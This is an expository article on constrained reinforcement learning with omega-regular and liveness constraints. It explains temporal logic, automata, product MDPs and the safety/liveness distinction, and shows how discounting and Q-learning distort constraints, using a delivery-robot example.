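# Liveness and omega-regular constraints in constrained reinforcement learning

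## What does a constrained learning agent need from a rule, and how are rules about endless behaviour written?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do, such as a cap on energy use or a ban on entering a hazardous area. Researchers usually state the limit as a budget, where each action has a cost and the total cost must stay below a fixed amount on average.

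A budget works well for a rule of the form "never do this", because each breach happens at a particular moment and can be counted against the budget then. It works less well for a rule about what the agent must eventually bring about or must keep doing forever. A robot that must keep returning to its charger forever has not broken the rule after an hour away, or even a year, because it may still go back. People who verify hardware and software worked with such rules long before machine learning researchers did. They write them in a temporal logic or, more generally, as *omega-regular properties*, which are sets of infinite behaviours that a finite automaton can recognise. Replacing the budget with such a property requires some definitions from both fields.

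### The budget and its cost per step

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action. A policy maps the history so far to an action, or to a probability for each action. It is *stationary* if its choice depends only on the current state. An agent that follows a policy forever produces a run, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions. Because chance affects each step, a policy determines a probability distribution over runs.

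The agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the agent commonly weights the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is called the discounted return. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one.

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a), never negative, and a budget B. The learner's problem is then

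$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B .$$

Many versions stop at a finite horizon or discount the costs as well, which keeps the second sum finite. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven kinds of constraint and count this one among the most popular. They attribute its appeal to the cost having the same form as the reward. If both use the same discount factor, a learner can add a weighted cost to the reward and train on the combined signal, using many existing algorithms. This formulation requires the learner to receive a number, c, at every step that measures how well it is following the rule.

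Even where the budget fits, it limits only the expected cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet it while still taking isolated unsafe actions. If entering a forbidden area costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that enters once in every ten runs stays within the budget. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) adds that it is difficult to work out which threshold would guarantee that the agent never visits an unsafe state, or always visits a desired one.

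### A delivery robot and its three rules

Consider a robot that carries parcels around a building. At any moment, it may or may not be in a wet zone (w), at a delivery point (d) or at its charger (c). These three true-or-false statements are called atomic propositions. A labelling function assigns to each state of the MDP the propositions that hold there, so every run yields an infinite sequence of labels. The robot has three rules about this sequence. It must never enter a wet zone, it must eventually reach a delivery point, and it must return to its charger infinitely often.

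Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such statements by adding a few operators to "not", "and" and "or". X φ means that φ holds at the next step. The formula φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before it. The other operators are defined using "until". F φ, "eventually φ", is short for "true until φ", and G φ, "always φ", is short for "not eventually not φ".

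In this notation the rules are G ¬w, F d and G F c. In the last rule, F c holds at a given moment if the robot is at the charger then or will be later, and G requires this at every moment. After each visit there must therefore be another, so the robot visits the charger infinitely often. Swapping the operators gives a different rule, F G c, which requires the robot to park at the charger at some point and never leave. "Until" gives further rules, such as ¬w U d, which requires the robot to deliver and to stay dry until it does, but lets it get its wheels wet afterwards.

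Omega-regular properties include everything LTL can express and more, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. A textbook example of a property that LTL cannot express is "c holds at every second step, whatever happens in between". An automaton can check it easily by tracking whether the current step is odd or even.

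### Automata as trackers of a rule

Such a machine is an automaton. It has finitely many states and reads the labels of a run one at a time, updating its state after each label, so its current state records the run's progress through the rule. In a Büchi automaton, the designer marks some states as accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it visits an accepting state infinitely often while reading it, a requirement called the Büchi condition.

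Each of the robot's rules needs only two states:

- For G ¬w, the automaton starts in *dry* and stays there until it reads w. It then moves to *spoiled*, which has no exit. The accepting state is *dry*, and the only way to visit it infinitely often is never to leave.
- For F d, the automaton starts in *pending* and moves to *delivered* when it reads d. Here *delivered* is accepting and has no exit, so a single delivery brings infinitely many visits.
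- For G F c, the automaton moves to *home* whenever it reads c and to *away* whenever it reads anything else. The accepting state is *home*, and the robot has to keep earning its visits for as long as the run lasts.

These three automata are deterministic, meaning that the current state and label determine the next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular property, and the parking rule F G c is one they cannot express. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton did express it. The automaton would have to reach an accepting state during any long enough stay at the charger, because the robot might never leave. But the robot could wait until that happens, drive away, return, and repeat this forever. The automaton would then visit accepting states infinitely often and accept, even though the robot never parked for good.

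One remedy is a stronger acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. The *away*/*home* machine with the single pair ({*away*}, {*home*}) then captures F G c exactly. Streett automata instead require that, for every pair, a run that visits the first set infinitely often also visits the second infinitely often. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses Streett automata because deterministic ones cover all omega-regular properties.

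The other remedy keeps the simple Büchi condition but lets the automaton choose between several possible next states for the same label. Such a nondeterministic automaton accepts a sequence if *some* way of making the choices leads to acceptance. Nondeterministic Büchi automata recognise every omega-regular property, but an agent acting under chance has to make the choices during the run, when the right choice may depend on what comes later. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. Its automaton accepts every sequence of a's and b's, so no sequence can break the rule, but at each step it has to commit in advance to the next letter. If a fair coin produces the letters, the chance of n correct commitments in a row is 1/2^n, so the chance of getting through the whole endless run is zero.

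Hahn and colleagues call an automaton *good for MDPs* if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of an accepting run, with the automaton's choices made as the run unfolds, equals the best probability that the labels obey the rule. Deterministic automata trivially meet this condition. The limit-deterministic Büchi automata produced by the usual constructions also meet it. Such an automaton has an initial part, where choices may occur, and a deterministic final part, which contains all the accepting states and which runs cannot leave.

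Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) describe one for a parking rule in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. Adapted to the robot, the automaton starts in a state where any label is allowed. At any time the agent may take a *jump*, a move that reads no label, into an accepting state. The automaton stays there as long as it reads c, and any other label sends it permanently to a sink. By jumping, the agent in effect predicts that the robot will stay at the charger from then on. If it jumps too early, the automaton ends up in the sink and can no longer accept, even if the robot later parks.

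Limit-deterministic automata are attractive for learning because they use a Büchi condition. Hahn and colleagues note that this condition can be translated into the goal of reaching certain states, whereas more complex conditions have no natural translation into rewards. However, the automata can be large, and building a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton from an LTL formula takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

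### Joining the tracker to the environment

A policy based only on a robot's position may not have enough information to follow a rule. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must walk back and forth between an office and a coffee room forever. Halfway along, the right direction depends on which room the robot visited last. The product MDP adds this information by pairing each state of the environment with a state of the automaton.

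An example environment for the charger rule G F c has three states: the door where the robot delivers (label d), the charger (label c) and a wet zone (label w). The robot starts at the door, where it can wait or return. Returning gets it to the charger with probability 0.9; with probability 0.1 it slides into the wet zone and cannot get out. At the charger it can stay or go to the door, and both moves always succeed.

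We build the product from the starting state. The automaton starts in *away*, reads the label d and stays in *away*, which gives the pair (door, *away*). From each new pair, we consider every action. The environment moves to a next state with its own probabilities, and the automaton reads the label of that state, which gives the next pair. We continue until there are no new pairs.

| Product state | Action | Next product state |
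|---|---|---|
| (door, *away*) | wait | (door, *away*) with probability 1 |
| (door, *away*) | return | (charger, *home*) with probability 0.9; (wet zone, *away*) with probability 0.1 |
| (charger, *home*) | stay | (charger, *home*) with probability 1 |
| (charger, *home*) | go to door | (door, *away*) with probability 1 |
| (wet zone, *away*) | none that helps | (wet zone, *away*) with probability 1 |

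Only three of the six possible state pairs (three times two) are reachable, because for this rule the automaton's state depends only on the latest label. With F d, the pairing would add information to the robot's position, because a robot at the charger that has already delivered would be in a different product state from one that has not. If the automaton has jumps, each becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state and leaves the robot where it is. A stationary policy on the product corresponds to a finite-memory policy in the original environment, with the automaton's state as the memory.

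On the product, a run satisfies the rule if it infinitely often visits a state containing an accepting automaton state. The satisfaction probability of a policy π for a rule φ, written P[π ⊨ φ], is the probability that a run of π satisfies φ. Like an expected cost, it is an expectation, but it averages a single 1 or 0 for each infinite run instead of a sum of per-step costs. Rules such as G F c have no per-step quantity to add up, and Voloshin and colleagues observed in 2023 that, without further knowledge of the MDP, a finite stretch of a run gives only evidence about satisfaction, never proof.

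### From endless visits to reaching a place

When the transition probabilities are known, one can still calculate the satisfaction probability exactly, because long-run behaviour in a finite MDP has a simple structure. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of permitted actions in each, such that the permitted actions never lead out of the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. The example has three end components: the charger with "stay", the door with "wait", and the wet zone. The door and the charger do not form one together, because the only way back from the door is "return", which can end in the wet zone.

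Luca de Alfaro proved the central fact about end components in 1997, and *Revelations* (2024) restates it in two parts. First, under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever in a run form an end component with probability 1, because an agent that kept using an action with some fixed chance of leaving would eventually leave. Second, within any end component, a policy that picks at random among the permitted actions stays inside and visits every state infinitely often with probability 1.

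The best satisfaction probability therefore equals the best probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting state. A run that satisfies the rule visits some accepting state infinitely often, so the end component in which the run settles contains that state. No policy can therefore satisfy the rule with higher probability than it reaches such a component. Conversely, a policy that reaches one with probability p can switch to roaming inside it on arrival, and so satisfies the rule with probability at least p. The same argument holds for a Rabin automaton, but there a component counts as accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from the first set and at least one from the second.

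In the example, only the charger's component contains an accepting state, and the robot can reach it from the door with probability at most 0.9, so this is the highest satisfaction probability for G F c. A robot that tries to shuttle between door and charger forever satisfies the rule with probability 0, because its chance of completing n return trips is 0.9^n, which tends to zero as n grows. It still reaches the charger nine times on average before it gets stuck. For a known MDP, a graph search finds the end components and a linear program finds the best route to them, in time polynomial in the size of the product. A learning agent cannot run this calculation directly because it does not know the transition probabilities.

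### Three ways to impose the rule

Suppose the robot also earns a reward of 1 each time it carries a parcel from the charger to the door. The satisfaction probability can serve as the constraint alongside this reward, and researchers have set different thresholds for it.

Zeitler and colleagues require satisfaction with probability one and look for the highest discounted reward among the policies that achieve it:

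$$\sup_{\pi\,:\,P[\pi \models \varphi]=1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is the natural reading of a hard rule, but it can be severe. The robot has no admissible policy if it starts at the door. If it starts at the charger, its only admissible policy is to stay there and deliver nothing, because any trip to the door requires a risky return.

If every policy might break the rule by chance, the agent needs a weaker requirement than certain satisfaction. Voloshin and colleagues (2022) require the highest achievable probability of satisfaction and minimise a cost among the policies that reach it. If some policy satisfies the rule with certainty, this requirement admits the same policies as before. If none does, the problem still has admissible policies. Starting from the door, the robot must return to the charger at some point and then stay there, which satisfies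 the rule with probability 0.9. It still may not take extra risk for more reward, so it may not make even one more delivery.

The remaining form fixes a threshold q and requires P[π ⊨ φ] ≥ q. With q = 0.8, the robot starting from the door can return to the charger, make one more delivery and return again, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Committing to a second extra delivery would lower the probability to 0.729 and break the constraint. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies this form with an agent that must keep returning to its charging station for ever with at least a minimum probability. The agent maximises the probability of servicing a collection of locations again and again, so neither the goal nor the constraint assigns a number to each step.

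## Why does only a safety rule show its violation at a definite moment?

A designer can penalize a breach only if a finite record of the run shows that the breach has happened. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi (2010) define a *bad prefix* of a rule as a finite sequence of labels that no infinite continuation can turn into a satisfying run. A *good prefix* is a finite sequence whose every infinite continuation satisfies the rule. Any record that contains w is a bad prefix for G ¬w, and any record that contains d is a good prefix for F d. Further steps never undo either status. Both definitions cover every continuation, including those that are impossible in the robot's building.

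### Safety, co-safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the underlying distinction in 1977, for programs that run side by side. Informally, a safety property says that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property says that some good thing eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the exact definition of liveness that researchers still use. In terms of prefixes:

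- A rule is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has a bad prefix.
- A rule is a *co-safety property* if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix.
- A rule is a *liveness property* if it has no bad prefix at all.

A rule is co-safety exactly when its negation is safety. Liveness is a separate condition that some co-safety rules also meet. The delivery rule F d is both co-safety and liveness, because a delivery satisfies it permanently and remains possible after any delay. The rule ¬w U d (stay dry until the delivery) is co-safety but not liveness, because getting wet before delivering is a bad prefix. It is not safety either, because a robot that stays dry and never delivers violates it without producing a bad prefix. Only the trivial rule that every run satisfies is both safety and liveness.

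Alpern and Schneider point out that the bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, whereas the good thing may be an infinite collection of events. Their example is a process that must make progress infinitely often, and G F c has the same form. They also argue that no definition of liveness could sensibly be broader. If no continuation of some finite execution could satisfy the rule, that execution would itself be a bad thing, and the rule would be at least partly a safety rule.

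### Splitting the robot's full rule

The robot's full rule, G ¬w ∧ F d ∧ G F c, is neither safety nor liveness, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) construct these two properties directly from prefixes. For a rule P, the safety property S is the set of runs that have no bad prefix for P. The liveness property L is the set of runs that either satisfy P or have a bad prefix for P.

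A run in both S and L has no bad prefix, so it can belong to L only by satisfying P. A run that satisfies P belongs to both sets, so S ∩ L = P. S is a safety property because any run outside it has a bad prefix for P, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If the sequence is bad for P, all its continuations are in L. If it is not, some continuation satisfies P and is therefore in L. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved the theorem again from their own theory of prefixes and checked the proof by computer.

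For the robot, any finite record without w can still satisfy the rule if a delivery and then endless charging follow, so the only bad prefixes are those that contain w. The safety part of the rule is therefore G ¬w. The rest, F d ∧ G F c, is a liveness property, and the full rule is the conjunction of the two.

A rule can have a bad prefix even when none of its clauses has one, so the whole rule has to be checked. F G c (park at the charger for good) and F G ¬c (stay away for good) are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both, so even the empty record is a bad prefix for their conjunction. Alpern and Schneider show that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi proved in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* that deciding whether an LTL formula is a liveness property is EXPSPACE-complete,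 so testing a whole formula can take memory exponential in its length. The corresponding test for safety needs only polynomial memory.

### The cost that matches a safety rule exactly

For a safety rule, a deterministic automaton can move to a rejecting sink as soon as it reads a bad prefix. The *dry*/*spoiled* automaton for G ¬w does this, with *spoiled* as the sink. Kupferman and Moshe Vardi build such detectors for safety properties in general, which reduces checking the rule to checking whether the system can reach a certain state. The detector's size may be doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula.

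Now charge a cost of 1 on the step when the product MDP first enters the sink, and 0 on every other step. Let T be the number of that step, counting from 0, with T = ∞ if the run never enters the sink. The total cost of a run is 1 if it violates the rule and 0 if it does not, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] = P_{\pi}[T<\infty] = 1 - P[\pi \models \varphi].$$

The budget B therefore limits the probability of violation, and requiring satisfaction with probability at least q is the same as setting B = 1 − q. The expected cost is 0.1 for a robot that returns once from the door and then stays at the charger, and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 for one that makes three return trips before staying there.

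*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines the risk of a policy as the same quantity, the probability that it ever reaches an error state. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) bounds this probability and maximises expected payoff among the policies that satisfy the bound.

Only the first entry into the sink should incur a cost. If every step in the sink had a cost of 1, the sum would measure how long the robot had been stuck, and a single slide into the wet zone would make it infinite. The detector can be late, because the undiscounted total is the same whenever the cost is incurred. Kupferman and Moshe Vardi also study such detectors, which miss some bad prefixes but eventually catch every violating run.

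### Discounting and late violations

Discounting makes the timing matter. With a discount factor γ, the expected cost becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, P_{\pi}[T=t],$$

which is never more than the probability of violation and can be far less. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for about 0.0066. A policy that is certain to break the rule at step 500 therefore meets a budget of 0.01.

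A learner can exploit this by stalling. Suppose γ = 0.9, the budget is 0.01 and the robot starts at the door. Returning at once has a discounted cost of 0.1, which exceeds the budget. If the robot waits 22 steps first, the discounted cost falls to 0.1 × 0.9²², or just under 0.01, and the policy becomes admissible even though the robot's chance of sliding into the wet zone is still one in ten.

A discounted budget limits early violations but not late ones. Any violation by step H has a weight of at least γ^H, so the probability of such a violation is at most B/γ^H. With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 2.7B for the first 100 steps, which is still useful. By step 1,000 it is about 23,000B, which is no restriction for B = 0.01. The discounted cost equals the probability of violation only in a modified problem, where the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. That assumption is reasonable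 for a robot that may be switched off at any time, but not for a rule meant to hold forever.

### No finite record breaks G F c

For the charger rule, G F c, not even an undiscounted cost works. After any finite record u, the robot could visit the charger at every step, which would satisfy the rule, so u is not a bad prefix. The robot could also never visit the charger again, which would violate the rule, so u is not a good prefix. G F c therefore has no bad or good prefixes.

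Therefore, no scheme of non-negative penalties can penalize every violating run and no satisfying run. Suppose one did, and take a violating run whose first positive penalty comes at step t. Now suppose the robot follows the same run through step t, then goes to the charger and stays there. This new run satisfies the rule but still includes the penalty at step t. The argument assumes only that the robot can still reach the charger. Penalizing every step away from the charger also fails, because a robot that is at the charger on every second step satisfies the rule but is penalized infinitely often.

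G F c also has a stronger property that Alpern and Schneider call *absolute liveness*. A rule is absolutely live if at least one run satisfies it and putting any finite beginning in front of a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022) express this for LTL by requiring that φ be satisfiable and equivalent to F φ. F d, G F c and F G c are all absolutely live.

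An absolute liveness property still holds when any finite beginning is added to a run that satisfies it. The rule "every parcel loaded is eventually delivered" is a liveness property but not an absolute one. A run with no loading and no delivery satisfies the rule, but adding one loading at the start makes the run violate it. Kazemi and colleagues restrict their learning method to absolute liveness properties partly because the method maximises a long-run average, which a finite beginning also does not affect.

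### Six classes of rule

Manna and Pnueli sort properties more finely, by how often a run's prefixes must be of a chosen kind. A safety property requires every prefix to be of that kind, and a co-safety property, which they call a guarantee property, requires at least one. Recurrence requires infinitely many, and persistence requires all of them from some point on. Combining safety and co-safety properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the obligation class, and combining recurrence and persistence properties likewise gives the reactivity class. The entries below describe the examples rather than whole classes, since a class also contains simpler rules.

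| Class | Example | What a finite record can show | Signal for a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬w: stay dry | Every violation, but never satisfaction | Cost of 1 on first getting wet; the expected total is the violation probability |
| Co-safety | F d: deliver once | Every satisfaction, but never violation | Reward of 1 on the first delivery; the expected total is the satisfaction probability |
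| Obligation | G ¬w ∨ F d: deliver if ever wet | Satisfaction by delivering, but not by staying dry; never violation | Cost of 1 on getting wet before any delivery, refunded on delivery |
| Recurrence | G F c: keep returning to the charger | Neither | Number of charger visits, infinite exactly when the rule holds |
| Persistence | F G c: park at the charger for good | Neither | Number of steps away from the charger, finite exactly when the rule holds |
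| Reactivity | G F d → G F c: keep charging if deliveries never stop | Neither | Two counts, one of deliveries and one of charger visits |

The refund in the obligation row is a negative cost, which the usual constrained MDP does not allow. The sum still settles at 1 or 0 because the robot's status changes at most twice, from owing no delivery to owing one and back. If the same scheme added 1 whenever the robot left the charger and subtracted 1 when it returned, the sum would alternate between 1 and 0 forever for a robot that kept leaving and returning.

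Manna and Pnueli note that the obligation class is exactly the overlap of the recurrence and persistence classes. The robot's full rule is a recurrence property because that class is closed under "and". The parking rule F G c is not a recurrence property, so no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize it.

### What a runtime monitor can never decide

Engineers face the same limits when they check running software with a runtime monitor, a program that watches an execution and reports a verdict once it has seen a good or bad prefix. A prefix is called *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad, so a monitor that has read it will never report a verdict. Under the most common definition, a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen et al., 2020) applied this test to 97 standard LTL patterns from software specification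 and found 42 not monitorable. For 40 of the other 55, a monitor could report violations but never satisfaction.

Amjad and colleagues show that every obligation property is monitorable. Above that class, a monitor can never reach a verdict on some rules, including G F c and the rule that every request must eventually receive an answer. For other rules, whether a verdict is possible depends on how the run begins. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) considers a rule that, for the robot, would be c ∧ G F c, meaning that it must start at the charger and keep returning. A monitor can report a violation if the robot starts elsewhere, but it will never reach a verdict if the robot starts at the charger.

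A rule can be monitorable even if its monitor detects violations of only one part of it. The robot's full rule is monitorable because any dry record can be extended into a bad prefix by adding a wet step. But its monitor will report only wet wheels, never a missing delivery or an abandoned charger, so a cost built from its verdicts would enforce only G ¬w.

Some monitors instead give a provisional verdict by treating the record so far as a complete run. Amjad and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with a rule that a flashing light must be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last observation. From such a verdict on G F c, the learner would know where the robot is now, but not whether it will keep coming back.

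### Adding a deadline

A designer can make violations of the charger rule detectable by adding a deadline, such as "never go 50 steps in a row without charging". An automaton counts the steps since the last visit, resets to zero at the charger and moves to a rejecting sink when the count reaches 50. The new rule is a safety property, so the exact cost described above applies to it. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed the same pattern in real-time systems. Requiring a response eventually is a classic liveness property, but requiring it within a fixed time behaves much like safety. The deadline adds a moderate amount of memory, since the product may need up to 51 automaton states for each state of the environment.

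Every run that meets the deadline satisfies G F c, so replacing G F c with the deadline can only make the rule stricter. The deadline rules out a robot that reliably charges every 60 steps. A longer deadline allows that robot, but no fixed deadline allows every run that satisfies G F c. If the gaps between visits last 1 step, then 2, then 3 and so on, the robot returns infinitely often but eventually misses any fixed deadline.

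Randomness makes the difference between the original rule and the deadline larger. Suppose the robot is at the charger with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of the past. It then satisfies G F c with probability 1. But the chance of no visit in a given block of 50 steps is 2⁻⁵⁰, and an endless run contains infinitely many separate blocks, so the robot also misses the deadline at some point with probability 1. The first miss takes about 2⁵¹ steps on average, so the deadline is harmless over any realistic mission. As a constraint on an endless run, it would exclude this policy, which satisfies the original rule.

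### Using the map of the environment

The other way to get a definite moment of violation is to keep the rule unchanged and use knowledge of the environment. Kupferman and Gal Vardi define bad prefixes relative to a system. A finite execution is bad if no continuation that the system allows satisfies the rule. Their example is a server that can enter an error state in which it stops sending responses. "Every request eventually gets a response" has no bad prefix in general, but for this server, an execution that enters the error state is one. They also define a probabilistic version, in which an execution is bad if the continuations that satisfy the rule have a total probability of zero. This version requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their exact probabilities.

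Similarly, the label w does not by itself violate G F c, but the robot cannot leave the wet zone, so once it enters, it can never charge again. More generally, a graph search on the product MDP finds every state from which no policy has any chance of satisfying the rule. These states form a dead region, and the designer can assign a cost of 1 the first time the agent enters it.

This cost detects only part of the failure, as three policies for the robot at the door show:

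| Policy | Probability of entering the dead region | Probability of violating G F c |
|---|---|---|
| Return once, then stay at the charger | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shuttle between door and charger forever | 1 | 1 |
| Wait at the door forever | 0 | 1 |

The waiting robot is certain to violate the rule but incurs no cost. At every step it could still return and succeed with probability 0.9, so it never enters the dead region. The expected cost is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of violation, because it excludes runs that violate the rule without entering the dead region.

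Under a single fixed policy, the violation of a liveness rule can also have a definite moment. Kupferman and Gal Vardi prove that if a finite system moves at random with fixed probabilities, then with probability 1 every violating run has a prefix after which the chance of satisfaction is zero. Such a system settles into an end component, and if that component does not contain the charger, failure is certain from the moment the system enters it, which is step 0 for the robot that always waits.

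A learner, however, keeps changing its policy, so the set of hopeless states changes too. The door is hopeless under a policy that always waits, but has a 0.9 chance of success under one that returns on the next step. A cost c(s, a) fixed in advance is the same under both policies while the robot waits. Putting a cost on every wait would also penalize a policy that waits ten steps and then returns, even though it satisfies G F c with the same probability as one that returns at once.

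## How is a constraint that something must eventually happen enforced?

Suppose the designer requires a delivery with probability at least q. Equivalently, the probability of never delivering must be at most 1 − q. This limit resembles a budget, but there is no step at which a failure can be counted against it, because F d has no bad prefixes.

The designer can pay for success instead. The robot earns a reward of 1 on the step when the product MDP first enters *delivered*, and 0 on every other step. Let T be the number of that step, with T = ∞ if the robot never delivers. The constraint is then

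$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = P_{\pi}[T<\infty] = P[\pi \models F\,d] \ge q .$$

The same reward works for any co-safety rule, if the robot earns it when the automaton first reads a good prefix.

### When the required goal competes with another

In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) study an agent that must meet this constraint while maximising the probability of satisfying a second co-safety rule. In their example, the agent must reach a required target with probability at least 0.9 and, subject to that, maximises its probability of reaching a bonus target. It starts at A or B with equal probability. At A it can try for the required target as often as it likes, with a one in ten chance of success each time, and then go to the bonus target, which it cannot leave. At B it can reach only one of the two targets.

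The best policy at A keeps trying until it reaches the required target and then goes to the bonus target, so it reaches both with probability 1. At B it picks the required target with probability 0.8 and the bonus target otherwise. Overall it reaches the required target with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and the bonus target with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that cannot randomise has to pick the required target at B, which lowers the bonus probability to 0.5. The agent also needs memory, because the right action at A depends on whether it has already reached the required target.

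A product with both automata provides that memory. Xuan and Wang prove that the agent needs only three modes on this product. It balances the two rules until one is satisfied, then switches to one of two modes that pursue only the remaining rule. A linear program finds the best such policy if the transition probabilities are known. The switch relies on a satisfied rule staying satisfied, so it does not carry over directly to rules such as G F c.

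*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs an undiscounted reachability constraint with a discounted reward. A learner that trains on a weighted sum of the two needs one discount factor for both. Discounting the reachability term as well would allow this, but it changes the constraint.

### Discounting favours haste

With a discount factor γ, a run that first reaches its goal at step k earns γ^k, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. Suppose the robot has two routes to the delivery point. A dry corridor takes 50 steps and always works. A shortcut takes 5 steps but works only 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot gets stuck for good. With γ = 0.99, the expected rewards are

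$$\text{corridor: } 0.99^{50} \approx 0.605, \qquad \text{shortcut: } 0.8 \times 0.99^{5} \approx 0.761 .$$

The learner therefore prefers the shortcut, although the corridor satisfies the rule with certainty. The corridor ranks higher only if γ^50 > 0.8 γ^5, which requires γ above 0.8^(1/45), or about 0.995. If the corridor took 500 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.9995. The designer cannot work out a safe value without knowing each route's length and failure rate. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward ranks policies correctly for all transition probabilities. If both routes were equally reliable, discounting would just select the shorter one, which is usually harmless.

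Discounting also changes how strict the constraint is. The discounted reward never exceeds the satisfaction probability, so a policy that meets the discounted constraint also meets the real one. But the discounted constraint can reject good policies. With q = 0.8, both routes satisfy the real constraint but fail the discounted one. With q = 0.6, the corridor just passes, but a one-step detour lowers its discounted reward to 0.599 and violates the constraint, even though the robot still delivers every time. For a safety rule, discounting the cost makes the constraint too loose, because late violations count for less.

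### Why learning is hard without a discount

Setting γ = 1 removes the distortion but also removes what makes the usual algorithms converge. Q-learning, one of the most common, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the best estimate at the next state. It is looking for a solution of the Bellman equation, which for reaching a goal reads

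$$V(s) = 1 \text{ at the goal}, \qquad V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \text{ elsewhere.}$$

Take the robot at the door and the rule F c, "reach the charger at least once". As before, returning succeeds with probability 0.9. If we fix the value of the wet zone at 0, the equations for the door are

$$Q(\text{return}) = 0.9, \qquad Q(\text{wait}) = \max\{Q(\text{wait}),\, Q(\text{return})\} .$$

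Any Q(wait) of at least 0.9 solves the second equation. The correct value is 0.9, since a robot that waits one step can still return afterwards. In general, the true probabilities are the smallest solution, but the Q-learning update doesn't steer the estimates towards it.

A false value can arise even if all the estimates start at 0. Suppose the learner gives the first sample of each action full weight. The first return succeeds, so Q(return) becomes 1. In the next episode the robot waits, and Q(wait) also becomes 1. Later returns sometimes fail, and Q(return) settles near 0.9. But Q(wait) can never fall, because each update moves it towards the larger of itself and Q(return). The estimated success probability of waiting therefore stays at 1, and a robot that always chooses the action with the higher estimate never reaches the charger.

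Xuan and Wang (2026) give an example of the same form in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, with a success probability of one half. If we had not fixed the wet zone's value, it would cause a similar problem, because its equation is V = V. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) describe a choice between an accepting state worth 1 and a dead loop whose equation is also V = V. A solution that assigns 2 to the dead loop makes the wrong action look better.

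Discounting removes the false solutions. If waiting multiplies the value by γ < 1, a positive value shrinks with each pass around the loop, so the only solution is Q(wait) = γ Q(return).

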